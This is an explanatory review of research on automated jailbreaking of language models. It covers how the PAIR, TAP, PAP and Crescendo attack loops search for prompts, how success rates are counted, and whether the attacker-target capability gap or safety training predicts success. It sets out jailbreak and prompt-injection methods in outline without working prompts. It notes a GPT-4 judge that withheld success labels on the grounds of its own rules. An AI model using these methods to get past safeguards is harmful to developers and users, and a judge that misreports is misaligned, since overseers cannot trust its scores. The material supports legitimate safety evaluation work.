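# The capability gap between attacker and target as a predictor of automated red-teaming success

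## How one language model attacks another, and how success is counted

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points before someone hostile does. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it mostly means writing prompts that get the model to break its developer's rules. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with fraud or weapons, and an attack that gets past this training is called a jailbreak. At first people wrote these prompts by hand, but since about 2023 researchers have also used language models to write them.

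In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran more than 600 attacker-target pairings and argue that the difference in general capability between the two models largely predicts the outcome. Rival views give more weight to the target's safety training, or to the attacker's specialised training and persistence. All these views rely on the same few attack methods and the same way of counting successes, which is less straightforward than it looks.

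### Why developers automate

Human red-teaming is slow, expensive and does not scale, because it depends on the creativity of people who have to be recruited, paid and supervised. It also exposes them to a great deal of toxic text, as Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. When they wrote, the main automated alternative was GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters, often gibberish, that makes the model comply. GCG needs access to the target's internal weights, and in their tests it used about 256,000 queries per goal. Their own method, in which one language model attacks another in plain English, took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to break Vicuna, an open chat model with little safety training. Developers can also read the resulting prompts to see what went wrong, which is hard with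 gibberish.

Human testers still have some advantages over automated attackers. Panfilov and colleagues note that people came up with several effective strategies, including attacks spread over many turns of conversation, that did not emerge naturally from automated methods. Once discovered, these strategies tend to work on many models.

### Attacker, target and judge

An automated attack of this kind has three parts. The attacker is the model that writes the prompts. The target is the model under attack. The judge is a model that reads the target's answer and scores whether it amounts to a successful attack. One round goes like this:

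1. The attacker receives a goal, meaning something the target should refuse to do, and proposes a prompt.
2. The target answers, usually with no knowledge of earlier rounds.
3. The judge scores the answer.
4. If the score falls short, the prompt, the answer and the score all go back to the attacker, which revises and tries again.

The loop stops at the first success or when the budget runs out.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines a successful jailbreak formally. Let M be the safety-trained model and P a harmful request that M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T to get a disguised prompt, T(P), and the model returns a response R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) is true. The judge compares the response with the original request P and is not given the disguised prompt. This matters because an attacker that keeps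 rewriting a request can drift into asking for something harmless, and a compliant answer to a harmless question isn't evidence of a jailbreak.

Automatic judges make mistakes, which distort the reported success rates. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 prompt-and-answer pairs and compared six automatic judges with the majority vote. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time but counted 16% of the failed attacks as successes. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, agreed only 76% of the time and missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, but it counted only 7% of the failed attacks as successes. They chose Llama Guard for that reason, so their published success rates are probably too low.

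Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, used GPT-4 as a judge. It sometimes wrote that an answer had done the forbidden task but did not mark it as a success, on the grounds that doing so would violate its own safety rules. They added a second judge to check the first one's reasoning.

Many researchers now use *HarmBench* (2024), which provides a standard set of harmful goals and a common scoring procedure. Its first release compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. Panfilov and colleagues use HarmBench's judge model only for final scores. Within their attack loop, the attacker model also does the judging.

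### Four ways to search

The four methods in the 600-pair study all run some version of this loop and differ mainly in how they look for a prompt that works.

In **PAIR**, the method of Chao and colleagues, the attacker writes a prompt and repeatedly revises it based on how it failed. The default is 30 independent attempts of at most three rounds each, because most successes came in the first or second round and the attacker repeated itself in very long runs.

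**TAP** replaces PAIR's single chain with a tree. At each step the attacker writes several variants of a prompt, and a judge discards those that have strayed from the goal before they are sent to the target. The method then branches only from the highest-scoring prompts that remain. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR as the special case with one branch and no pruning.

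**PAP** varies the style of persuasion. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) listed 40 techniques from social science, such as logical appeal and expert endorsement, and trained a model to rephrase a harmful request using each one. If one technique fails, the attacker tries the next in a new session.

**Crescendo**, from Russinovich and colleagues, works toward the goal gradually over a conversation. The attacker opens with an innocuous question related to the goal, then builds each later question on the target's previous reply. When the target refuses, the attacker deletes that question from the conversation and asks a different one.

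Mehrotra and colleagues tested how much the search procedure adds by itself, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full tree search succeeded on 84% of goals with about 23 queries each. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even when they repeated the attack enough times to use more queries than the full version. Without pruning, it succeeded on 72% and used more than twice as many queries. Because the success rate changed this much with the same attacker model, comparing two attackers means little unless both use the same method.

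### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of test goals on which at least one attempt succeeds within the attempt budget, which is the number of tries allowed per goal. The rate can depend heavily on this budget.

Suppose a test has 50 goals and an attacker has an 8% chance of success on each try at any of them. With one try per goal, it will succeed on about 4 of the 50, a success rate of 8%, and the target looks safe. With 25 tries per goal, the chance of at least one success on a given goal is 1 − (1 − 0.08)^25, or about 88%, so the same attacker will succeed on about 44 of the 50 goals against the same target.

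Repeated attempts also raise the success rate of real attacks, though less neatly. Against GPT-4, Crescendo succeeded in 56% of individual runs on a 50-task test, and it broke 49 of the tasks (98%) at least once in ten runs. Russinovich and colleagues call the first number the "attack success rate", while most later work would use that term for the second. They ran PAIR on the same tasks and got 40% per run and 76% over ten runs. If every task had the same 40% chance of being broken on each run, ten runs would have broken more than 99% of them. So the tasks must differ a lot, with some broken easily and others almost never, and extra attempts help less than the simple formula suggests. This also means nobody can reliably convert a one-try figure into a 25-try figure without running the tries.

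Papers also differ in what they count as one attempt. A "trial" of PAP is a pass through all 40 persuasion techniques, so Zeng and colleagues' result of over 92% success within ten trials on three models allows up to 400 prompts per goal. One run of Crescendo is a whole conversation, with up to ten rounds in the original. *PsychoPass* (2026) runs the same attack with eight turns and at most two deleted questions, where the original allowed ten deletions. Success rates for Crescendo in different papers can therefore measure noticeably different things.

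Allowing many attempts helps when comparing attackers, because the result then depends much less on the judge. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and judges of different strength. When they counted only the prompt that the judge ranked highest, success rose with the judge's capability, because better judges picked better prompts. The choice of judge made almost no difference once they counted a goal as broken if any of 25 prompts worked. Their main results use this worst-case measure, which is sensible if a single breach does the damage but will overstate the danger where a service cuts off users after a few suspicious requests.

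Xu and colleagues criticize the field for relying too heavily on success rates. Even when the rate is well specified, an attack can score well and still fail to reproduce consistently from one run to the next.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is easy to confuse with prompt injection, an attack in which instructions planted in material that a model reads change what it does for its user. The terms overlap in the literature. For example, *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen et al., 2024) lists prompt injection as one strategy for jailbreaking.

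Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and asks for something the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Forwarding email is an ordinary task that the model should perform when its user asks, so training it to refuse harmful requests does not obviously help. The model has to work out whose instructions to follow, and it could be good at one of these defences and poor at the other. PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo are all jailbreak methods, so the 600-pair result is about jailbreaks.

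### Why an exam score stands in for capability

Measuring the capability gap between two models requires scoring both on the same scale. The scores must come from something other than the attacks, or the prediction would be circular. Panfilov and colleagues use MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They convert each score p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches a score between 0 and 1 into an unbounded scale. The capability gap is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's, so it is positive when the attacker is the more capable model. MMLU-Pro scores are available even for closed commercial models.

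The justification for using exam questions in chemistry and law to predict persuasion and resistance is that models good at one test tend to be good at the others. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. A single underlying component accounted for about 71% of the variation, and the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 67.5%. One broad exam is therefore a fair guide to the rest, but the remaining 29% of the variation may reflect skills that matter to an attacker and that the exam measures poorly.

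MMLU-Pro scores are a less reliable stand-in for targets than for attackers, because a developer can give two models with the same score very different amounts of safety training. Panfilov and colleagues accept that MMLU-Pro is a limited measure of defence and suggest that the computing power used for safety training might be a better one, but developers rarely publish that figure.

### What researchers knew before 2025

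The early papers chose attackers largely for their willingness to attack. Chao and colleagues compared three attackers against Vicuna on 100 goals. Mixtral, an open model, succeeded on 88%, Vicuna on 78%, and GPT-3.5, the largest of the three by their count, on only 69%. They suspected that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and because it was hard to make it keep to the required output format. Mehrotra and colleagues also wanted an attacker that would not refuse, and chose Vicuna. Zeng and colleagues trained their own rephrasing model because safety-trained models often refused the task. Russinovich and colleagues instead used GPT-4, among the strongest models then available, for their Crescendo attack, and noted that its performance depends on the attacker's capabilities. None of these choices separates the effect of capability from that of willingness to attack. Panfilov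 and colleagues later addressed this by using unlocked models, whose trained refusals they had removed, and they attributed Crescendo's original success to its GPT-4 attacker.

Evidence was mixed on whether more capable targets were harder to break. Zeng and colleagues found GPT-4 slightly easier to persuade than GPT-3.5 and proposed that better models understand persuasion better and so are more susceptible to it. But after three trials the success rates were 88% against GPT-4 and 86% against GPT-3.5, a difference of one goal out of 50, and after ten trials GPT-3.5 was marginally easier to persuade. Mehrotra and colleagues used Vicuna-13B, a small model even then, to break GPT-4o on 94% of goals, though GPT-4 did the judging and pruning. The same setup succeeded on only 4% of goals against Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model than GPT-4o but one with heavy safety training. In 2024, those two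 results gave reason to doubt that capability protected a target at all.

Ren and colleagues made the broader comparison. They worried that many safety benchmarks simply track general capability, which would let a developer present a bigger model as a safer one. They gave each model a capability score and computed its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. More capable targets were better at resisting jailbreaks that imitate human tactics, and Panfilov and colleagues credit Ren's team as the first to quantify this relationship. The correlation cannot separate capability from safety training, since the developers of the most capable models may also train them hardest to refuse. Weak targets also make it harder to interpret. According to Panfilov and colleagues, Huang, Li and Tang later found that weak models often fail to produce harmful answers because they are not competent enough,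 and a judge will score that as a failed attack.

All of this work compared different targets under the same attack, or a handful of attackers on one target. The 600-pair study was the first to vary the capability of attacker and target together.

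## The case that the gap decides: an experiment on 600 pairs of models

Panfilov and colleagues argue that an attacker's success depends on how its capability compares with the target's. An attacker often succeeds against targets that it matches or exceeds in capability, but its success falls off quickly once the target is more capable. On this view, a developer can conclude little from an attacker's strength without knowing how strong the target is.

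A deployed chatbot becomes easier to break each time a stronger model becomes available to attackers, even if the chatbot itself hasn't changed. The team therefore recommends that developers retest deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out, and measure a new model's skill as an attacker before releasing it.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, first posted in May 2025, covered more than 500 pairs of models and two attack methods, PAIR and Crescendo. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 covers more than 600 pairs, adds the attacks TAP and PAP, and includes Claude models as targets. The title changed from "scaling laws" to "scaling trends", which is a fairer name for a pattern found in a few dozen models.

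### The grid of attackers and targets

The 22 attackers are open-weight models from families such as Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen. Their MMLU-Pro scores range from 0.15 to 0.62. The lowest score is barely better than guessing, since most questions offer ten answers. The team first unlocked the models so they would not refuse to attack, which changed their MMLU-Pro scores by at most 4 points.

The 29 targets include ordinary safety-trained versions of open models and closed commercial models from Google (Gemini), OpenAI and Anthropic (Claude). Pairing them with 22 attackers gives 638 possible pairs. Identical safety training for every target would have removed a source of noise, but the team judged it too expensive and too unlike what companies do. Instead, they gave every target the same system prompt, taken from Llama 2. With that prompt, the targets rarely complied with direct harmful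 requests, so a successful attack generally reflects the attacker's work. Because safety training still varied between developers, the team trusted trends within a model family more than comparisons between families.

The team tested each pair on the first 50 goals in HarmBench, with about 25 attempts per goal. A goal counted as broken if HarmBench's judge marked at least one answer as a success. Where the team ran several methods on a pair, they kept only the best result. For example, if an attacker broke 21 of a target's 50 goals with PAIR, 27 with TAP and 18 with Crescendo, the pair's score would be 54%.

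Each score is imprecise because it is based on only 50 goals. A pair with a true success rate of 50% could easily score anywhere between about 36% and 64%. Taking the highest of several such scores also raises the result slightly. A difference between two particular pairs therefore means little unless it is large. Trends across hundreds of pairs are much more reliable, because chance errors mostly average out.

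### Stronger attackers break more goals

The team scored each attacker by taking its best result against each target and averaging over all the targets. This average rises almost linearly with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both measures ranked the attackers identically, is above 0.88 in the revised paper's introduction and above 0.84 in its results. The first version gave 0.84 in both places, so the lower figure is probably left over from it. Either correlation is high, considering that MMLU-Pro contains nothing about attacking other models.

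Once refusals are removed, capability and attack success correlate well. This supports Chao and colleagues' suspicion that GPT-3.5 was a poor attacker partly because of its safety training.

The weakest attackers, such as a model that scores 0.15 on MMLU-Pro, may fail simply because they lose track of the goal or make poor use of the feedback after a refusal. For stronger attackers, something more like persuasion may matter, since attack success tracked scores on the exam's social-science questions more closely than scores on its science and engineering ones.

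Removing refusals makes a model willing to attack but doesn't teach it how. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that models with only their refusals removed did poorly compared with models trained to attack. The grid therefore measures how well general capability carries over to a task the attackers were never trained to do.

### Stronger targets hold out better

For targets, the team used a harsher measure, the highest success rate that any attacker achieved against that target with any method. They reasoned that the average attacker doesn't matter, because one strong attacker is enough to breach an application.

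This worst-case rate falls as the target's capability rises. The decline is gradual until the target's score reaches 0.62, the level of the strongest attacker, and steep after that. An S-shaped curve fitted to these points accounts for 83% of the variation between targets (R-squared 0.83). The fit leaves out four early Llama models, which resisted far better than their exam scores would suggest. Excluding them improves the fit, so the 83% applies only to targets that behave normally, and nobody can tell from an exam score alone whether a new target will behave normally.

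Much of the argument for the gap comes from where the curve steepens. Success starts dropping fast just as targets overtake the best attacker, and there would be no particular reason for that if capability simply made targets tougher. The timing could still be a coincidence, since the study has only one "best attacker" level. A cleaner test would add attackers that score, say, 0.8 and check whether the steep part moves up with them.

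The team also fitted a separate curve for each target, using all the attackers that tried it, but these fits are weaker evidence for the gap than they look. Within a single target, the gap is just the attacker's score shifted by a constant, so a good fit shows only that stronger attackers do better against that target. The gap becomes informative when the curves for different targets line up. In the first version, the curves for the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Vicuna targets had a similar shape. The Llama 3 curve had the same general form, but attackers needed a bigger advantage to reach the same success rate.

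In the most impressive check, the curve for the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results on closed reasoning models that were not used to fit it. No attacker that trailed its target by more than 3.5 on the log-odds scale succeeded on more than 20% of the goals. A gap of 3.5 is roughly the difference between scoring 15% and 85% on the exam.

The straight line for attackers can result from averaging the S-shaped curves for individual targets. Against a single target, success stays low for weak attackers, climbs as attackers become more capable, and then levels off near the top. The climb starts at a higher attacker capability for stronger targets, so the average over many targets rises fairly steadily.

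### Why a stronger target should be harder to fool

Greater capability may not protect a model. A more capable model has more information worth extracting, and Zeng and colleagues suspected that it might also be easier to persuade.

Panfilov and colleagues give two reasons for expecting the opposite. More capable models are better at following their developers' safety guidelines, and they are better at reasoning about what the user is after. The second reason matters for the methods in the study, which all hide the purpose of a request in some way. Crescendo, for example, depends on the target not noticing where a series of harmless-looking questions is heading, and a target that notices early can refuse.

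They also cite work by Zaremba and colleagues, who found that attacks succeed less often when the target uses more computing power to reason before it answers. This evidence is useful because the extra reasoning happens at the time of use, so the comparison can hold the target's safety training fixed. Boreiko and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often when more computing power is used to generate them. Both findings are consistent with the idea that more computing power helps either side.

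Safety measures have improved alongside general capability, through better training and filters placed around the model. Panfilov and colleagues treat this as a separate trend that also makes models harder to jailbreak. They note that *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, forecasts without empirical evidence that AI systems will eventually become impossible to jailbreak. They claim only that both trends point that way for human-like attacks that work through conversation alone.

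The restriction to human-like attacks matters because these reasons apply to attacks in ordinary language, where the target's only defence is to recognise the disguise. A request hidden in a cipher can do harm only if the target is capable enough to decode it, so a more capable target could be more vulnerable.

### Better methods let weaker attackers succeed

The team also fitted the curve separately for each attack method. The slope hardly changed between methods, but a better method shifted the whole curve, so that an attacker could be further behind the target and still succeed. A better method can therefore partly make up for a less capable attacker, and the success rate at a given gap depends on the method.

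TAP did best overall in the revised study. The first version compared only PAIR and Crescendo. PAIR did better when both had the same number of queries, but Crescendo did better on the more robust targets.

Later tests suggest that the ranking of methods depends on the target. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), Crescendo broke Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, on every goal in an average of 9.4 trials, while TAP succeeded on 96% of goals and needed 25.4 trials. Because 85% of all attacks on Llama Scout succeeded in that test, the number of trials is a better basis for comparing the two methods than their success rates. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared attack families on three much better-defended Claude models and found that the strongest attack varied among them. Persuasion in the style of PAP worked almost as well as TAP's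 search against Fable 5.1 but was far behind it against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

This makes the worst-case measure depend on which methods the team tried. A target that looks robust to PAIR may be weak against an attack that nobody ran on it. That doesn't undermine the finding that stronger attackers do better with a given method.

### A second set of goals

The experiment used only the first 50 goals in one benchmark, which is a narrow base for a general claim. On some HarmBench goals, a weak target's inability to do the task may also be mistaken for resistance to the attack.

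The team therefore repeated the experiment on ClearHarm, a collection of requests chosen to be unambiguously harmful, using only PAIR. Attackers succeeded more often than on HarmBench, but their success varied with the capability gap in the same way. The relation was about equally strong, with a correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.67 on HarmBench.

That is decent evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one list of goals, but weaker evidence that the gap predicts attack success precisely. Correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 leave a lot of scatter, which is expected if models with the same exam score differ in how hard they are to break. The repeat also used a single method and the same general approach to attacking, so it could not show whether the choice of attacks affects the curve.

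### The strongest targets faced only weaker attackers

The team could unlock only models whose weights they had, and the best of those scored 0.62, lower than every closed reasoning model in the test. The most capable targets therefore faced only weaker attackers. This is the study's largest omission, and it leaves half the claim, what happens when the attacker is stronger, untested for the models people most want to know about.

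For these models, the grid shows that weaker attackers do badly, and worse the further behind they are. It cannot show that a stronger attacker would do well, because that part of the curve is based on open targets, such as the Qwen and Mistral models, which are less capable and come from different developers. A closed model might be as vulnerable to an attacker with a higher exam score as a Mistral model is, or its developer's safety work might still protect it, as it did for the early Llama models, which stayed robust even against much more capable attackers.

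The closed models also faced fewer kinds of attack. The team did not run Crescendo or PAP on them, and ran TAP only with the strongest attackers. Each pair's score is the best result across methods, so a target that faces fewer methods will tend to look safer. This probably exaggerates the drop at the top of the capability scale, but nobody can say by how much without running the missing attacks. Leaving out Crescendo is most likely to matter, since it did better on robust targets in the first version.

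Much stronger open models have appeared since then, so researchers could now fill in part of the missing region by attacking the same closed models with attackers that are equally or more capable. If success stayed low despite a positive gap, that would be strong evidence against the view that the gap determines success.

### Tests by other researchers

No one appears to have repeated the whole experiment, but several later studies test parts of the claim. The evidence about attackers is better than the evidence about targets.

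*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) ran TAP with two attackers, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, and kept everything else the same. GPT-5 did 1.2 to 1.6 times better when each attack had to work on a single task, and 4.2 to 11.8 times better when one attack had to work across many tasks. The attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, so the result extends the claim that stronger attackers do better to a different kind of attack. The experiment doesn't test the effect of the gap itself, since only the attacker changed.

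The large difference between those two ranges need not mean that capability works differently in the two cases. On an S-shaped curve, the same step in log-odds multiplies a low success rate more than a high one. A step that raises a success rate from 60% to 87% would raise one of 5% to 19%, nearly four times as high. If attacks that must work everywhere start from a lower rate, as seems likely, the shape of the curve explains some of the difference.

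The claim that more capable targets are harder to attack has clearer counter-examples. *RedTWIZ* (2025) reports that PAIR succeeded 18.7% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 36% against the more capable Llama 3.3 70B. GCG, which searches for strings of characters, had the opposite pattern, with 34.5% against the small model and 17% against the large one. PAP scored 16% against both. A single pair of models can't overturn a trend across 29 targets, and Llama models already fit that trend poorly in the original study. But both models come from the same developer, so differences between companies' general approaches to safety are a less likely explanation.

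*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest independent test. Three leading models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20, each attacked all three, including a copy of itself. The attacker played a user who wanted a persuasive essay against an established fact, such as evolution or the safety of vaccines, and had five turns to get it. Each pairing had ten conversations on each of six topics, for a total of 540. A conversation counted as a success if the target wrote such an essay at any point.

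| Attacker | Against Grok | Against Qwen | Against Opus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0% | 5% | 30% | 12% |
| Qwen | 15% | 28% | 58% | 34% |
| Opus | 17% | 40% | 65% | 41% |

The attackers differed a good deal, with Opus the best and Grok the worst. On average, they broke Opus in 51% of conversations, Qwen in 24% and Grok in 11%. The gap account would not predict this order. If a single quality made a model both a good attacker and a hard target, Opus should have been the hardest to break, but it was the easiest.

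Several features of the test weaken this conclusion. The attackers were ordinary commercial or open models that had not been unlocked, and some resisted the task. Grok tended to get stuck refusing, and Nogueira and colleagues attribute some of Qwen's failures on the most offensive topics to its declining to argue the case. The ranking of attackers therefore reflects willingness as well as skill, a problem the 600-pair study solved by unlocking its attackers. Companies also differ over which essays a model should refuse to write, so the ranking of targets partly reflects company policy. Opus often wrote the climate-denial essay but insisted on adding a note that it was one-sided advocacy, and the judge counted these essays as successes.

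The topic mattered as much as the models. As a target, Opus wrote the creationist essay in all 30 conversations and the Holocaust-denial essay in none. On the three topics that targets refused most firmly, the differences between attackers shrank towards zero, so extra skill helped little where the refusal was strong enough.

Nogueira and colleagues chose models of roughly equal standing, so their experiment cannot test the steep drop in success that Panfilov and colleagues found when a target is far ahead. It does suggest how much success varies for reasons other than the gap when the gap is small. Among nine pairings of comparable models, success ranged from 0% to 65%, and both extremes came from models attacking copies of themselves, where the capability gap is zero by definition.

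## The case that the target's safety training matters more

Models of similar capability can differ widely in how easy they are to break, and the obvious explanation is that their developers trained them differently to refuse harmful requests. A developer decides how many harmful requests to train on, whether to include disguised ones, and how many refusals of harmless requests to tolerate. On this view, exam scores predict resistance mainly because the companies with the most capable models also work hardest on refusals.

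Panfilov and colleagues partly agree. They hypothesize that success depends on the attacker's ability to attack minus the target's ability to defend, and they equate the ability to defend with the extent of safety training. The exam score is only a proxy for that, so the disagreement is about whether it is a good enough one.

### The early Llama models

The four early Llama models that the 600-pair study left out of its fit are some of the best evidence for the rival view. They are the three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and Llama 3 8B, from 2024. (The B figure is the number of parameters in billions, a rough measure of a model's size.)

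The published curves show how far these models depart from the trend. For each target, the team fitted a line, log-odds of success = k × gap + b. The slope k is how quickly the log-odds rise with the gap, and b is the log-odds when attacker and target are equally capable.

Llama 2 7B scores 0.21 on MMLU-Pro and the best attacker scores 0.62, a gap of 1.81 in log-odds. The published slope and intercept for this target are k = 1.18 and b = −4.15, so the predicted log-odds of success are 1.18 × 1.81 − 4.15 = −2.01, a success rate of about 12%. Vicuna 7B has almost the same exam score, 0.22, but the same attacker's predicted success rate against it is about 93%. This version of Vicuna was built from the Llama 2 base model, so the difference must come almost entirely from later training, which for Vicuna included little about safety.

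Panfilov and colleagues do not report these percentages or the other predictions below, which are new calculations from the published values. The 12% is especially rough because the line for Llama 2 7B explains only 16% of the variation in success rates, and nearly half of the actual results fall outside its 95% prediction intervals. A better fit would change the 12% but is unlikely to close a gap of 80 percentage points.

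Panfilov and colleagues suspect two causes. The Llama 2 models refuse even some harmless requests, so they also turn down many disguised harmful ones. Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on examples of attacks, and this may have protected it against the particular methods in the study.

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models, and their results fit the second explanation. PAIR succeeded on 37% of goals against Llama 3 8B, compared with 51% against Qwen2.5 7B and 79.5% against Mistral 7B. But an attack that tunes its wording using signals from inside a model succeeded 97% of the time against Llama 3 8B, about as often as against the other two. Llama 3 8B's protection seems to cover only some kinds of attack.

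Some of the early Llama models' resistance may also come from following a safety prompt unusually well. All the targets ran with the system prompt written for Llama 2, but models respond to such prompts differently. When Xu and colleagues added safety reminders to the system prompt, PAIR's success rate fell by 78% against Llama 3 8B and by only 15% against Mistral 7B. For PAP, the reductions were 94% and about 1%. Following the prompt well is still a result of training, but it would not protect a model whose operator left the prompt out.

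Panfilov and colleagues reply that later Llama releases returned to the trend, which suggests the four exceptions were temporary. The return is also evidence that training matters. Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, have nearly the same exam scores (0.40 and 0.41), but the best attacker's predicted success rate is about 34% against the older model and 69% against the newer one.

### Why a good fit for one target doesn't test the gap

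A good fit for one target is weak evidence that the capability gap predicts red-teaming success. Let A be the attacker's exam score in log-odds and T the target's. The line for a target is k × (A − T) + b, which equals k × A + (b − k × T). Within one target's data, only A varies, so b − k × T is a constant. The data determine k and that constant, but any value of T fits equally well if b changes to match.

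For example, if someone mistakenly recorded Llama 3.1 8B's exam score as 0.90 instead of 0.41, the line would fit the attack results exactly as well, and b would move from −0.43 to about 3.3. Because the fit would be equally good with the wrong score, it can't show that the target's score matters.

The same problem limits the team's comparison of four ways to define the gap, such as the plain difference in scores or the difference in log-odds. Average R-squared ranged from 0.57 to 0.66, with the log-odds version at 0.64. Because every fit held the target fixed, the comparison shows only which scale suits the attackers' scores.

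If the gap alone determined success, k and b would be the same for every target. Across the 27 targets with published values, b ranges from −4.15 for Llama 2 7B to 2.98 for Qwen2.5 32B. An attacker exactly as capable as its target should therefore succeed on fewer than 2% of goals against Llama 2 7B and about 95% against Qwen2.5 32B. The slope k also varies, from 0.92 to 2.31.

Some variation in b is compatible with the weaker claim that the gap predicts success on average and safety training adds scatter. That claim becomes less useful as the scatter grows relative to the effect of capability.

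### A larger Llama that is easier to break

The two sizes of Llama 3.1 are convenient to compare because they come from the same developer and release. The table gives predicted, not measured, success rates for a hypothetical attacker with an exam score of 0.50 against these and some other targets.

| Target | Exam score | k | b | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.45 | −0.43 | 52% |
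| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 1.65 | 1.52 | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.58 | 1.38 | 0.09 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 2.15 | 2.80 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.53 | 1.39 | 1.63 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.56 | 2.30 | 2.98 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.63 | 2.05 | 2.83 | 85% |

The attacker is more capable than Llama 3.1 8B and less capable than Llama 3.1 70B, yet it should do better against the 70B model, with expected success rising from 52% to 71%. If both targets shared the 8B model's curve, success would instead fall to about 28% because the 70B model has a higher exam score.

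The Qwen2.5 models fit the gap account. In log-odds, the exam score rises almost exactly as much from the 7B to the 72B model as it does between the two Llama 3.1 models, while k and b hardly change. Success falls from 96% to 85%, almost the 84% predicted by the 7B model's curve. The decline looks mild only because success starts so close to 100%. The exception is the 14B model, which is harder to break than both larger Qwen2.5 models.

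Incompetence is unlikely to explain why Llama 3.1 8B is harder to break, though it can make a weak model look safe. Qwen2.5 1.5B scores only 0.31 on the exam, and the same attacker's predicted success rate against it is 96%. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.41, so it should be competent enough for its answers to count as successful attacks.

Differences between developers also look large compared with the effect of capability. Six models in the study (the four in the table, plus Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small) score between 0.56 and 0.63 on the exam, but predicted success against them ranges from 41% to 92%.

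The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the published values of k and b seem to date from the study's first version, which used two attack methods, and the lines for the models in the table explain between 63% and 81% of the variation in log-odds. But the order of the two Llama 3.1 models is probably right, since their b values are almost two units apart and RedTWIZ also found PAIR more successful against a 70B Llama model than against Llama 3.1 8B.

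### Tests on newer models

Several later studies credit training over size. The clearest comparison comes from Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*. They ran five attack strategies, including Crescendo and a new method of their own, on 50 HarmBench goals against four open-weight models. These are the success rates, averaged over the five strategies:

| Target | Average success |
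|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 31.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% |

Within gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, the larger model was harder to break. The pattern did not hold across families, since Llama 3.1 70B was easier to break than gpt-oss-20B despite having more than three times as many parameters. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that a developer's approach to safety training matters more than size when the models come from different families.

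That conclusion is about model size, which is a poor guide to capability across generations. The gpt-oss models are about a year newer than Llama 3.1 and reason before they answer, so gpt-oss-20B may well be more capable than the Llama model. If so, the result fits the capability-gap explanation. Without exam scores for both models, the comparison isn't evidence against that explanation.

The gap between the two gpt-oss models also depends on the number of attempts allowed. With 10 attempts per goal, the new method succeeded on 40% of goals against the 120B model and 76% against the 20B model. With 100 attempts, it succeeded on 90% and 100%, so the larger model's advantage was much smaller.

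Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also sent the 40 attacks that had worked best against gpt-oss-120B, unchanged, to five closed models. The attacks succeeded 90% of the time against GPT-4o mini and 70% against both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% against Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the differences come from the targets. Opus is larger than Sonnet but was no harder to break. Seven attacks succeeded against Opus and six against Sonnet, which again suggests that the company's methods matter more than the model's size.

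This test used the companies' public services, which may include filters around the model, so it can't show how much of the resistance comes from training. Claude also isn't always more resistant than other models. In the persuasive-essay experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, Opus 4.7 was the easiest of three leading models to break. The strength of a developer's safety training can vary with the kind of request, in which case no single number for the target, whether an exam score or a measure of training effort, will predict every result.

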